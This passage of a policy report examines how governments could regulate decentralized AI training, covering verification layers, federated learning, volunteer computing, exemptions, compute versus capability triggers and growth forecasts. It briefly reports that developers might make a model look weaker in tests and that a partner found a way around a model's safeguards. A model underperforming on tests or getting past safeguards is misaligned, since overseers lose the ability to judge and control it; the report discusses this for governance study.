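Exporting countries could also make membership a condition for receiving advanced chips. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls to keep AI hardware concentrated in cooperative states. Such pressure has drawbacks for countries that depend on both the United States and China. In the first nine months of 2026, for example, the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor, at about 60 billion ringgit, but China and Singapore each invested about 38 billion.

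### Record sharing and the six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose that companies declare their large computing clusters and what they use them for, and that a "Verifier", either a government or an international body, check the declarations. They count thousands of chips under one organization's control as a large cluster even if the chips are in many places, so the three-country run would need a single declaration. They assume the Verifier can see all the parts. If three national authorities do the checking, they need shared records to see the whole run.

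The paper also addresses the risk that small violations in different categories could add up to a large one, by setting the threshold for each of two categories at half the overall limit. If three countries took the same approach, each would set its threshold at a third of the limit, or about 3.3×10^25 FLOP, and all three jobs in the example would be reportable.

Shared records are only declarations, and the paper's six layers are ways of checking whether declarations are true and complete:

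| Layer | What it could add to the shared records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed evidence of what each job did | Existing features are probably hackable |
| Devices that log data passing between chips | Evidence of which sites exchanged updates, if they also cover outside connections | Encryption can make the data unreadable |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check on each site's compute | Too imprecise for small discrepancies |
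| Whistleblower programs | Staff who know that the jobs are one project | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between sites | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence from countries that stay out | Other countries can't easily verify it |

The three technical layers need years of development, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is a working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, not trials. The last three layers need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs and checks that follow chips from the factory to disposal to remain effective when a developer splits its training across small sites. They are less optimistic about satellite images and inspections of suspected sites. Intelligence agencies have also helped detect nuclear violations, which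 the IAEA has often learned about from national governments.

When the records add up to more than the threshold, the authorities could respond in stages, much as cloud providers could with flagged jobs. Baker and colleagues list temporary pauses and partial penalties among the later steps. They also suggest that a host government's failure to report a violation could be a sign that it was involved, which would give governments a reason to enter their records promptly.

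A small group of governments could start sharing information without a treaty. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea already work together on evaluating models, and the AI Act permits confidential exchanges once the partners sign an agreement. They could add shared records to the open trial of training logs suggested earlier and locate the trial's sites in several of their countries.

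## Costs for federated learning, volunteer science and pooled public computing

A shared register of large computing jobs would also include projects that governments want to encourage. Google and Apple have trained keyboard software on their customers' phones, volunteers lend home computers to medical research, and a 2026 proposal would have European countries jointly train AI models across their data centers. These projects all spread work over many sites, so rules aimed at decentralized training can burden them too.

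### Federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data that many people or organizations hold, without gathering the data in one place. According to Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, hospitals have used it to train on medical records and banks to train fraud detection systems. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, describe how it worked for Google's phone keyboard:

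1. The server selects hundreds to thousands of available phones.
2. Each phone downloads the current model and trains it on what its owner has typed.
3. The phone uploads the changes to the model, but not the text.
4. The server averages the changes and starts the next round with the improved model.

Federated learning follows nearly the same steps as low-communication training. An internet company that saw only encrypted traffic could tell the two apart mainly by the size of the updates. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes keyboard models with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, so an update takes at most about 26 megabytes at 4 bytes per value. A compressed update for a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.9 gigabytes.

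The keyboard models also need very little compute. The longest run, for Brazilian Portuguese, had 3,600 rounds with at least 6,500 phones in each, or about 23 million phone sessions. Assuming each session trained a model of 4.4 million parameters on 1,000 words, the run used about 6×10^17 FLOP, which is about 160,000 times below the EU's 10^23 threshold and 16 million times below 10^25. A single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could do that much computation in under half an hour. This estimate leaves out earlier training on public web pages, but a model this small would have to train on nearly 4 quadrillion words to reach 10^23 FLOP.

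A hospital network could use far more compute. If 20 hospitals each ran a server with eight H100s for 30 days at 40% of rated speed, they would perform about 1.6×10^23 FLOP, which is above 10^23 but only a sixtieth of 10^25. A model that finds tumors in scans would still usually fall outside the EU's category of general-purpose models, because it doesn't generate language or images.

Federated learning may not stay this small. AI World argues that a leading European model would exceed 10^25 FLOP, and that building one seems to require federated learning because of restrictions on moving data.

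#### Privacy and record-keeping

Federated learning avoids keeping some of the records that regulators want. With secure aggregation, the server can compute the average of the phones' updates but can't read any single update. Google's system also discards each phone's internet address before averaging. A rule that made Google identify every contributor would undo part of this protection. Google could report the total compute without weakening the protection, because it can estimate the total from the size of the model and the number of rounds and phones.

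In Google's newer system, phones upload their training data in encrypted form, and the training takes place in trusted execution environments on Google's servers. The phones release data only to programs listed in a public log. Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning because their definition depends on the owners' control over the data, not on where the training happens. Moving the training off the phones removes a limit on model size.

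### Folding@home

Folding@home, founded in 2000, uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. Its organizers divide each simulation into "work units" that computers can run independently. Each unit takes from tens of minutes to a few days, and a computer contacts the project's servers only when it starts and finishes one.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the project grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in less than three months. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) estimates that it peaked at 1.01×10^18 operations a second, with about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. That was five times the peak speed of the fastest conventional supercomputer of the time. The simulations revealed more than 50 hidden pockets in the virus's proteins where a drug might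 attach.

At that speed, the network would perform 10^23 operations in about 28 hours and 10^25 in about 115 days. But the network was running simulations, not training AI, and Kryś and colleagues warn against treating the figure as AI computing power. AI training needs frequent exchanges between machines and a lot of memory, which most of these machines could not have provided.

For its work on the virus, the project also used a method that runs a batch of simulations, picks the most promising results, and starts the next batch from them. An outside observer might not be able to tell from traffic alone whether computers that download a file, work for hours and upload a result are doing science or training AI.

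### Testing three kinds of rule

A government could write a rule for split computing in at least three ways:

- **Per site:** any site above 16 H100-equivalents must register, as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.
- **Across a network:** any network above 100 H100-equivalents must register, whatever it computes.
- **Training only:** duties apply to any training run above 10^25 FLOP, counted across all sites.

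| Project | Per site | Across a network | Training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google keyboard model | No | Depends on which phones count | No |
| The 20 hospitals above | No | Yes | No |
| Folding@home at its peak | No | Yes | No |
| AI training at 200 sites with 15 H100s each, for 100 days | No | Yes | Yes |

The per-site rule does not cover Folding@home because almost every volunteer's hardware is far below the threshold. The project's GPUs averaged about 0.3% of an H100's rated speed. The rule also does not cover the AI training run that the government wants to find.

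The network rule covers Folding@home, whose peak speed equaled about 1,000 H100s on paper. It would cover volunteer projects more easily as home computers improve, since 280,000 RTX 5090s would match about 59,000 H100s in speed. The rule would also have to specify which machines count. If a phone performs 1 trillion operations a second, the 6,500 phones in one round of keyboard training equal about 7 H100s, but all 16.6 million phones in the Brazilian Portuguese group equal about 17,000.

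Only the training rule separates the AI run from the other three projects. It is also the hardest rule to check, because someone has to find out what the machines are doing. At the false-alarm rate in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, a GPU classifier would wrongly flag about 8,600 of Folding@home's 280,000 GPUs. Few volunteers would agree to have their computers monitored anyway. Asking the organizers for the software and a sample of work units would be more practical.

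### Europe's plan to pool data centers

Some governments may want to promote split training themselves. In July 2026, the research organization RAND published a study of how Europe could use it to train leading models. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, examine three obstacles:

- **Power:** Split training would help a lot. Utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one giant one, and the sites can apply for grid connections in different countries at the same time.
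- **Chips:** Splitting adds no chips, but it lets developers combine clusters that are individually too small. At the start of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.4 million in the United States.
- **Politics:** More countries would host a site and share the benefits, which should make agreement easier.

The study projects about 3.2 million H100-equivalents in Europe by 2030 and at least 19.4 million in the United States. Its recommendations include mapping spare grid capacity and fiber connections, approving a set of sites in advance, and clarifying how data-protection rules apply when training data crosses borders within the EU. Epoch AI has concluded that developers could coordinate a large training run across dozens of sites thousands of kilometers apart, which supports the study's technical premise.

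If Europe's 123,000 H100-equivalents all worked on one model at 40% of their rated speed, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in about two and a half days and 10^26 in about 24 days. The developer would have systemic-risk duties under the AI Act, just as it would if it had trained the model at one site. The proposed treaty, which sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, would ban the model. A cap on bandwidth between sites could make the project impossible, and a rule that treated training across several sites as suspicious would flag a publicly funded program.

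The EU can avoid this conflict by regulating training runs by size rather than method. The sites would be easy to register, and a public project would have a known coordinator. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele also want the EU's AI Office to monitor trends in distributed training, which would help it supervise these models.

Europe's need for so much pooled computing for single models is less certain. The think tank interface points out that Europe has only one leading AI developer, Mistral, and considers it more realistic to build large public AI data centers for many different users. A rule based on the network's total capacity would then fit poorly, because it would treat hundreds of unrelated small jobs like one large training run.

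### What is known about the burden

Rahman's ratings are among the few estimates of what compliance would cost. Official figures, such as those for the January 2026 export policy, mostly cover paperwork.

The most relevant objections are to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposed rule on customer checks by cloud providers. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the i2Coalition, a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized businesses, asked the Commerce Department to reconsider and expressed "grave concerns" about the rule's effects on companies and on internet users who value their privacy.

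In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF objected that the government had not shown why the rule was needed or how it would work. It also warned that foreign customers might see the rule as US government interference. Trade groups have an interest in lighter regulation, but the request for evidence was reasonable.

The proposed rule would have required providers to certify their compliance every year. According to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, the certification would have covered their services, the numbers of employees and customers, and all foreign resellers. Much of this work costs about the same whatever the size of the company. At a hypothetical $200,000 a year, compliance would take 2% of revenue for a provider that earns $10 million and 0.02%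 for one that earns $1 billion. The rule never took effect, so nobody has measured its actual cost.

A September 2024 proposal would have required companies to report quarterly on large models and clusters, covering what they had done that quarter and what they planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to file seven more quarterly reports, over nearly two years, confirming that nothing had changed.

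These duties were meant for a few very large companies and would be much more burdensome at a lower threshold. If 1,000 university laboratories each exceeded the lower threshold for one quarter and spent 10 hours on each of eight reports, they would spend 80,000 hours in total, about a year of full-time work for 40 people. Folding@home could not have given six months' notice of its growth in 2020 because its organizers didn't know that a million devices would join.

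There seems to be no official estimate of the cost to universities, hospital networks or volunteer projects. Before setting a low threshold, a government could ask about 20 of them to fill in a draft form and record how long it takes.

### Exemptions and their loopholes

**Exempting small training runs** would protect the most people for the least effort. A limit of 10^23 FLOP would exempt Google's keyboard models and a typical university project from reporting. Because several exempt runs can contribute to one large model, the limit should apply to the model's total compute. It should also count only training, or Folding@home would lose its exemption after little more than a day at peak speed.

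An exemption for science or medicine would cover Folding@home and the hospitals directly. But it would depend on what organizers say they are doing, and the same machines can switch to other work. An exemption for "federated learning" would be even looser, because Google's current definition of the term could include training inside an ordinary data center.

As a partial solution modeled on Google's public log, an exempt project could publish the programs it runs and set its computers to run no others. Google's programs can still load unpublished settings while they run, so an authority might also need to inspect those settings.

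**A limit on model size** is simple to apply. A limit of 1 billion parameters would be more than 150 times the size of the largest keyboard model, so that model would be exempt. A model just below the limit would need about 1.7 quadrillion tokens of training to reach 10^25 FLOP, so very few developers could use the exemption for a run of that size. But developers can join small models into a larger one or distill a large model into a small one. The exemption should end when someone combines exempt models into one that exceeds the limit, though this rule would not cover distillation.

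If projects had to register instead of getting a license, they could start as soon as their organizers notified the authority. That suits volunteer science, which may have to grow quickly in an emergency, and the organizer would file one form instead of a million volunteers each filing their own. But a developer could register a dangerous run and finish it before officials read the form. The authority would therefore need the power to pause registered projects, and licensing would still make sense for training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

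Exemptions can be expensive to obtain, too. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* explains that cloud providers could have avoided the 2024 customer checks by setting up a program to deter abuse of their services. The firm calls the requirements, such as regular updates and staff training, "fairly stringent." A large provider might already meet them, but the exemption could cost a small one as much as the checks.

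An automatic exemption would work better for small projects. Training runs below 10^23 FLOP and computing that isn't training would need no application. For runs between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, the organizer would file a short registration listing the total compute, the purpose and a contact person. Covenant-72B would have needed only that form. The organizer of the hospital project in the example would also have to file one, but the individual hospitals would not.

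## Replacing compute triggers with capability, developer or deployment triggers

The registration and licensing thresholds proposed so far are all based on total training compute. Some critics would rather have legal duties triggered by what a model can do, how large its developer is, or how many people use it.

### Two criticisms of compute thresholds

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that a compute threshold is hard to keep at the right level. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies unless lawmakers raise it. But developers also learn to do more with less compute, so a higher threshold misses models as capable as those lawmakers meant to cover. By Ball's account, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original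 GPT-4 on important tests within 18 months of GPT-4's release.

Ball thinks decentralized training adds to the problem because it could hide the full scale of a developer's computing from the government. He also expects that developers could avoid customer checks that are triggered by a certain amount of compute per data center.

When he wrote this in 2024, nobody knew whether training could run across data centers with different owners or on different types of chip. Since then, Covenant-72B has combined machines from many owners and Pluralis-8B has combined several kinds of Nvidia card, which strengthens his argument. The argument is strongest against thresholds for a single site or customer, because splitting a run doesn't reduce the model's total compute.

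Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no law includes a justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP as a threshold, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at a given scale. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, mainly predict how well a model continues a piece of text, and researchers often base them on fewer than 100 models. Some practical abilities, such as writing code, improve fairly predictably with compute, but others are much more erratic.

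Hooker also points to small models that outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. This is weaker evidence about compute than it seems, because a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. Llama-3 is also newer, so part of the difference comes from better methods.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises the further problem that some models give better answers when they can compute for longer, so a model below the threshold might perform like one above it. But this effect has limits, and according to the paper, a model at GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times as much computing per answer.

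### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is only a crude proxy for risk. They think it can justify inexpensive duties, such as notifying an authority and testing the model, but that expensive duties need better evidence.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues for registration, which it says often has little downside. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well.

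Heim and Koessler give rough ratings to several possible measures, including these three:

| Measure | Relationship to risk | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training? | Ease of outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | Yes | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | No | Medium |

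The last rating for compute is too generous for split training, because each company renting out chips may see only part of the run. Compute still has the advantage of being known before training.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. This argument supports using compute to find the most advanced models, but it is less helpful for decentralized models, which have so far been well behind them.

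### Capability triggers

The EU's AI Act already has a capability trigger in addition to its compute threshold. The Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, and the provider can try to show that it doesn't.

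The law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the Act also allows other evidence of capability, such as benchmarks. A distilled model could therefore have systemic-risk duties even if its own training compute was below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its size, training data and number of users.

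The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities that would change as the technology does.

Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does, but their results are less certain. Small changes in a question can produce very different answers, and testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. Heim and Koessler warn that developers might also make a model look weaker than it is.

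*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a capability trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. The law would have to require testing for some models, and it would need another criterion, such as compute, to decide which ones.

### Developer triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models. Their sample text covers any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer this figure only as an illustration.

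US regulators oversee many banks and insurers as whole companies because their products change quickly, whereas drug regulators approve one product at a time. A rule for the whole company can also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee. Officials also wouldn't have to decide whether an updated model counts as new.

A company might restructure to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a move to be obvious because so few companies are involved, and banking and labor law already have tests for treating related businesses as one.

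California's SB 53 uses developer size in a more limited way. It places extra duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, but only if they have already met the compute test. The revenue threshold therefore reduces the burden on smaller companies without replacing the compute trigger.

A broader option is a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch was considering one for AI in 2026, and proposes that it bind all frontier developers. The law would still have to define "frontier developer".

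### Deployment triggers

A deployment trigger applies when someone hosts a model, sells it or offers it to enough users. Under the AI Act, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market, which is one of the criteria for designation. The Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create.

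User numbers are a good guide to how many people a fault could affect, but a much weaker guide to risks that arise before release, such as someone stealing a model and misusing it.

Rules for particular uses can also cover far more than lawmakers intend. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer who merely advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. This reading is a stretch, but it shows how much a rule's scope depends on its definition of a regulated use.

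### One model under four triggers

The earlier example of a permissionless run with 500 contributors, no manager and automatic file-sharing is a hard test for all of these triggers. Suppose it uses 2×10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold.

| Trigger | When it could first apply | Who would have the duty? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training | Whoever planned the run, if anyone did | Nobody may report the total |
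| Capability | After training | A provider, if there is one | The model is already public |
| Revenue or research spending | Probably never | Nobody | The whole project |
| Hosting or users | After release | Hosts and companies that offer the model | Private copies |

A **capability** trigger is easier to apply here than to some commercial models, because anyone can download the parameters and an authority can test the model without the developer's cooperation. But the results come too late to prevent the model's release. Designation by the European Commission might also have no practical effect, because the systemic-risk duties fall on a provider and this model may not have one.

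A **developer-size** trigger would miss a training run of 2×10^25 FLOP even if an authority treated all the contributors as one organization. H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need about 14 million chip-hours for the run, which would cost about $28 million at the earlier assumed price of $2 an hour. That is less than 3% of the $1 billion threshold in the sample text. The network would have to perform about 7×10^26 FLOP in a year to reach $1 billion on compute alone.

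Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this type of gap. Their approach may be inadequate, they say, if models well behind the most advanced ones become very dangerous, and they have no very good answer for regulating those models. Their proposal is for the largest companies, so it isn't a serious alternative for decentralized training.

A **deployment** trigger covers more of the people who would use the model. Even at 1 byte each, the model's 70 billion parameters would take up 70 GB, more than twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Many people would therefore rely on a company to run it, and an authority could regulate that company. A small group with its own server would not need such a company. The EU's count of business users might also miss the model, because nobody has to register to download a shared file.

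A compute trigger is the only one of the four that could apply before the model exists. If a training run has no coordinator, however, an authority would first have to discover the run, and could then do little more than publicly warn the contributors.

### The June 2026 intervention

In June 2026, the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of what they could do, without citing a compute threshold. Mythos 5 was the company's most advanced model, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use.

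On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. According to the company, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the order followed a claim by a government partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. The partner said it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave users abilities close to those of Mythos 5. Anthropic responded that the demonstration uncovered only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

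According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some trusted US organizations on June 26 and withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

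OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy proposal from an advocacy group, says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." The Anthropic and OpenAI cases support the claim that the criteria are unspecified, but two cases are too few to show whether this happens regularly.

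A government can evidently act on a model's capabilities without waiting for the model to cross a compute threshold. But without a published test, Anthropic could not know in advance what would lead to an order, or what it had to change for the government to lift it. If the company was right about other models, restricting only its own did little to reduce the risk.

The intervention is also a poor precedent for decentralized models. Anthropic could disable access because customers used its models as a service. For the network in the example, a government would have no company to send the order to, and people could keep running their own copies.

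### Using compute first and capability second

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds are not substitutes because each has a different function. Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models to examine, and test results to decide which precautions their developers must take. For a decentralized run with a coordinator, that could work as follows:

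1. The coordinator reports a planned run above 10^25 FLOP.
2. Independent testers examine the model before anyone publishes the parameters.
3. If they find no dangerous abilities, the coordinator can release the model and drop any unnecessary precautions.
4. If they find some, the coordinator has to reduce the danger first or keep the parameters private.

The testers should also try further training and other improvements, since users of an open model will do the same. Unlike a developer that offers its model only as a service, the coordinator of an open model can't correct a mistake later.

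Testing would also correct for the compute count's tendency to overstate the capability of models trained in split runs. Rahman's simulation suggests that such a run can exceed a threshold and still produce a fairly weak model.

The number of tests could become a problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 of them will exceed 10^26. If a team of five needed a month to test each of the 165 models, the work would take about 69 person-years.

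Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. An authority would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5% to 10%. This would limit the authority's workload, but developers couldn't know in advance where their models would rank.

A threshold that rises with the training compute of the largest models would also tend to exclude models trained in a decentralized way. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. If that model used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, about 200 times the compute of Covenant-72B. A moving threshold makes sense if the aim is to study the newest abilities, but not if a certain level of ability is dangerous however capable other models are.

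Authorities could combine the two approaches by keeping a fixed compute threshold for notification and using an index like Hooker's to decide which reported models to test most thoroughly. Every coordinator would know in advance whether to report a run, and testers could spend most of their time on the models that seemed most dangerous.

Authorities would also need the power to test public models that nobody reported, including those below the compute threshold. If such a model proved dangerous, they could require hosts to remove it and companies to stop offering it. In the example of a run that nobody manages, these would probably be the first legal duties to have any effect.

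## When to act, and how strongly

Models trained in a decentralized way are still well behind the best ones, so governments have some time before they need their strictest measures. How much time depends on how fast decentralized training grows and how long each measure takes to set up.

### Growth so far

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute for decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Compute for the largest training runs of any kind was growing about fivefold a year, a rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still listed in November 2026.

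Epoch AI doesn't expect slow connections to stop this growth. INTELLECT-1 used only fairly basic methods to reduce traffic, and heavier compression could in theory have allowed a model eight times as large, which would need about 64 times as much compute. Finding enough chips is harder. The largest active network in late 2025 had about 1/300 of the effective speed of a leading data center. The biggest companies are unlikely to add their own chips to such networks, because they can afford more efficient data centers. Epoch AI therefore thinks decentralized developers are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade.

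### When runs would pass the legal thresholds

Covenant-72B, reported in March 2026, used about 4.8×10^23 FLOP. If the largest decentralized run grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time in years until it reaches an amount of compute *C* is:

t = log(C / 4.8×10^23) / log(g)

At 20-fold growth, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes log(20.8) / log(20), or about one year.

Catching up with the leading companies takes longer because their runs are growing too. The largest run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth would put the largest run at about 1.5×10^27 FLOP by March 2026. Covenant-72B was therefore between 1,000 and 3,000 times smaller than the largest run. If decentralized runs grow 20-fold a year and the largest runs grow fivefold, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year and closes in 5.0 to 5.8 years.

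| Yearly growth of decentralized runs | Pass 10^25 (EU) | Pass 10^26 (California) | Catch the largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | March 2027 | End of 2027 | 2031 |
| 10-fold | July 2027 | July 2028 | 2036 or 2037 |
| 5-fold | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 | Never |

Even at fivefold growth, decentralized training runs would pass both fixed legal thresholds before 2030, years before they would catch up with the largest runs. A model that passes a threshold isn't necessarily among the most capable. At the end of 2027, the largest run would use about 250 times as much compute as a decentralized run of 10^26 FLOP.

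### Why the growth may not last

Epoch AI uses two existing networks to estimate how large decentralized training could become. At its peak speed, Folding@home could have performed about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The project's own 2021 paper reports a speed less than half as high, which would give just under 10^25 FLOP. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same investment in AI chips could support a training run of 3×10^27 FLOP.

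From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than in 2025, and that their fast growth could last three to six years. These ranges are inconsistent, because at 20-fold annual growth, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. On that basis, growth would slow between early 2027 and late 2028, when decentralized runs would still be far smaller than the largest training runs.

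Growth since March 2026 has also been uneven. The 20-fold trend implies a run of about 4.5×10^24 FLOP by December, but the Pluralis run that ended in June used less than a tenth of Covenant-72B's compute. This shows how much the growth rate depends on a few projects, though one smaller run doesn't disprove the trend.

Those projects can have trouble finding and keeping contributors. Lidin and colleagues had to extend Covenant-72B's training schedule by 13,500 steps, about a week at their reported pace, because fewer participants joined than planned. Covenant AI, the company behind the run, later left the Bittensor network, and the price of Bittensor's token fell by about 18%, according to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*. The company's founder accused a Bittensor co-founder of having much more control than the network's image suggested, but nobody had independently confirmed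 the claim at the time. Since Bittensor pays contributors in its token, a lower price also makes it harder to attract computing power.

The leading companies' growth could also slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that these companies have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely. If their runs grew only 2.5-fold a year, as fast as sales of AI computing power are growing, decentralized runs growing 20-fold a year would catch up in early 2030. But a decentralized run would then need about 5×10^28 FLOP, roughly 17 times the estimate based on Bitcoin.

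### How urgent is the problem?

Several researchers saw no emergency in February 2025, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz thought fears of losing track of AI training were overstated, because only about a dozen companies had enough data-center compute to train a leading model, even across several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. A secret network of large sites would also need major fiber-optic construction, which would be easy to notice.

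The point about ownership still holds for the largest runs, but the point about fiber is weaker for smaller ones, since Covenant-72B used ordinary internet connections. Transformer also warned that the situation could change if developers relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and needs less communication between chips. The evidence since then is mixed. Prime Intellect used decentralized reinforcement learning on more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, but it trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

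Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk. That is a reason to delay strict rules while the models stay far behind, but not to delay preparation. The researchers also say that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly, and they want a better estimate of how much computing power decentralized networks could gather. Developers' forecasts are not a reliable substitute for that estimate. Decentralized AI startups aimed to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, but Covenant-72B, published in 2026, is comparable to models from 2023.

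#### The argument for acting early

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide they need to. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, lists 15 developments that could cause this and rates how reversible each one is. He considers advances in distributed training difficult to reverse and continued improvement in training methods almost impossible to reverse. The two reinforce each other, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model and distributed training makes it easier to use unmonitored chips.

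Mistakes could also be permanent. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few, and no one can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett thinks governments may recognize a point of no return only after passing it. He therefore wants them to start tracking chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, follow advances in AI capabilities, and work on diplomacy between the United States and China.

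This reasoning could justify almost any precaution, because the point of no return is invisible. Most of Barnett's proposals are modest, but some would have noticeable drawbacks now. For example, he suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent from cloud providers instead, which would affect many universities. He also acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring of training may matter less to governments that rely mainly on legal liability or companies' safety reports.

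#### The argument against treating AI separately

Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, questions whether governments can regulate AI separately from other computing. His *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) describes AI as part of a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. His *It's just distributed computing* adds that large-scale machine learning has been part of this system since the rise of the internet and raised the same policy concerns then. A conference abstract for *Rethinking AI Governance* says that "no clear line can be drawn" between governing AI and governing the wider system, and that some proposals would require "extraordinary centralizations of power".

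If he is right, controlling the compute used for AI eventually means controlling distributed computing in general. The objection is convincing against bandwidth caps, which affect every internet user, and against registration rules that cover volunteer science projects. It is much weaker against a duty that applies only to training runs of at least 10^25 FLOP, because very few organizations do anything on that scale.

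The objection becomes stronger as thresholds fall. Barnett agrees that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model. He sees this as a reason to act while large clusters are still necessary. Mueller's argument suggests caution about building a system of control that governments might later extend to ordinary computers.

### Sorting the responses

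Governments can act on both concerns by starting with measures that are cheap and easy to undo. The times for legal measures in the table below are rough estimates. The US Commerce Department's January 2024 rule on cloud customers was still unfinished a year later, but its 2026 rule on remote access took effect immediately.

| Response | Time needed | Easy to undo? | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
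| Public list of known runs | Months | Yes | Almost none |
| Common reporting format and detection research | 1 to 2 years | Yes | Low |
| Whistleblower rewards | 1 to 2 years | Yes | Very low |
| Licenses for coordinators of runs above 10^25 FLOP | 1 to 2 years | Yes | Almost none until runs get that large |
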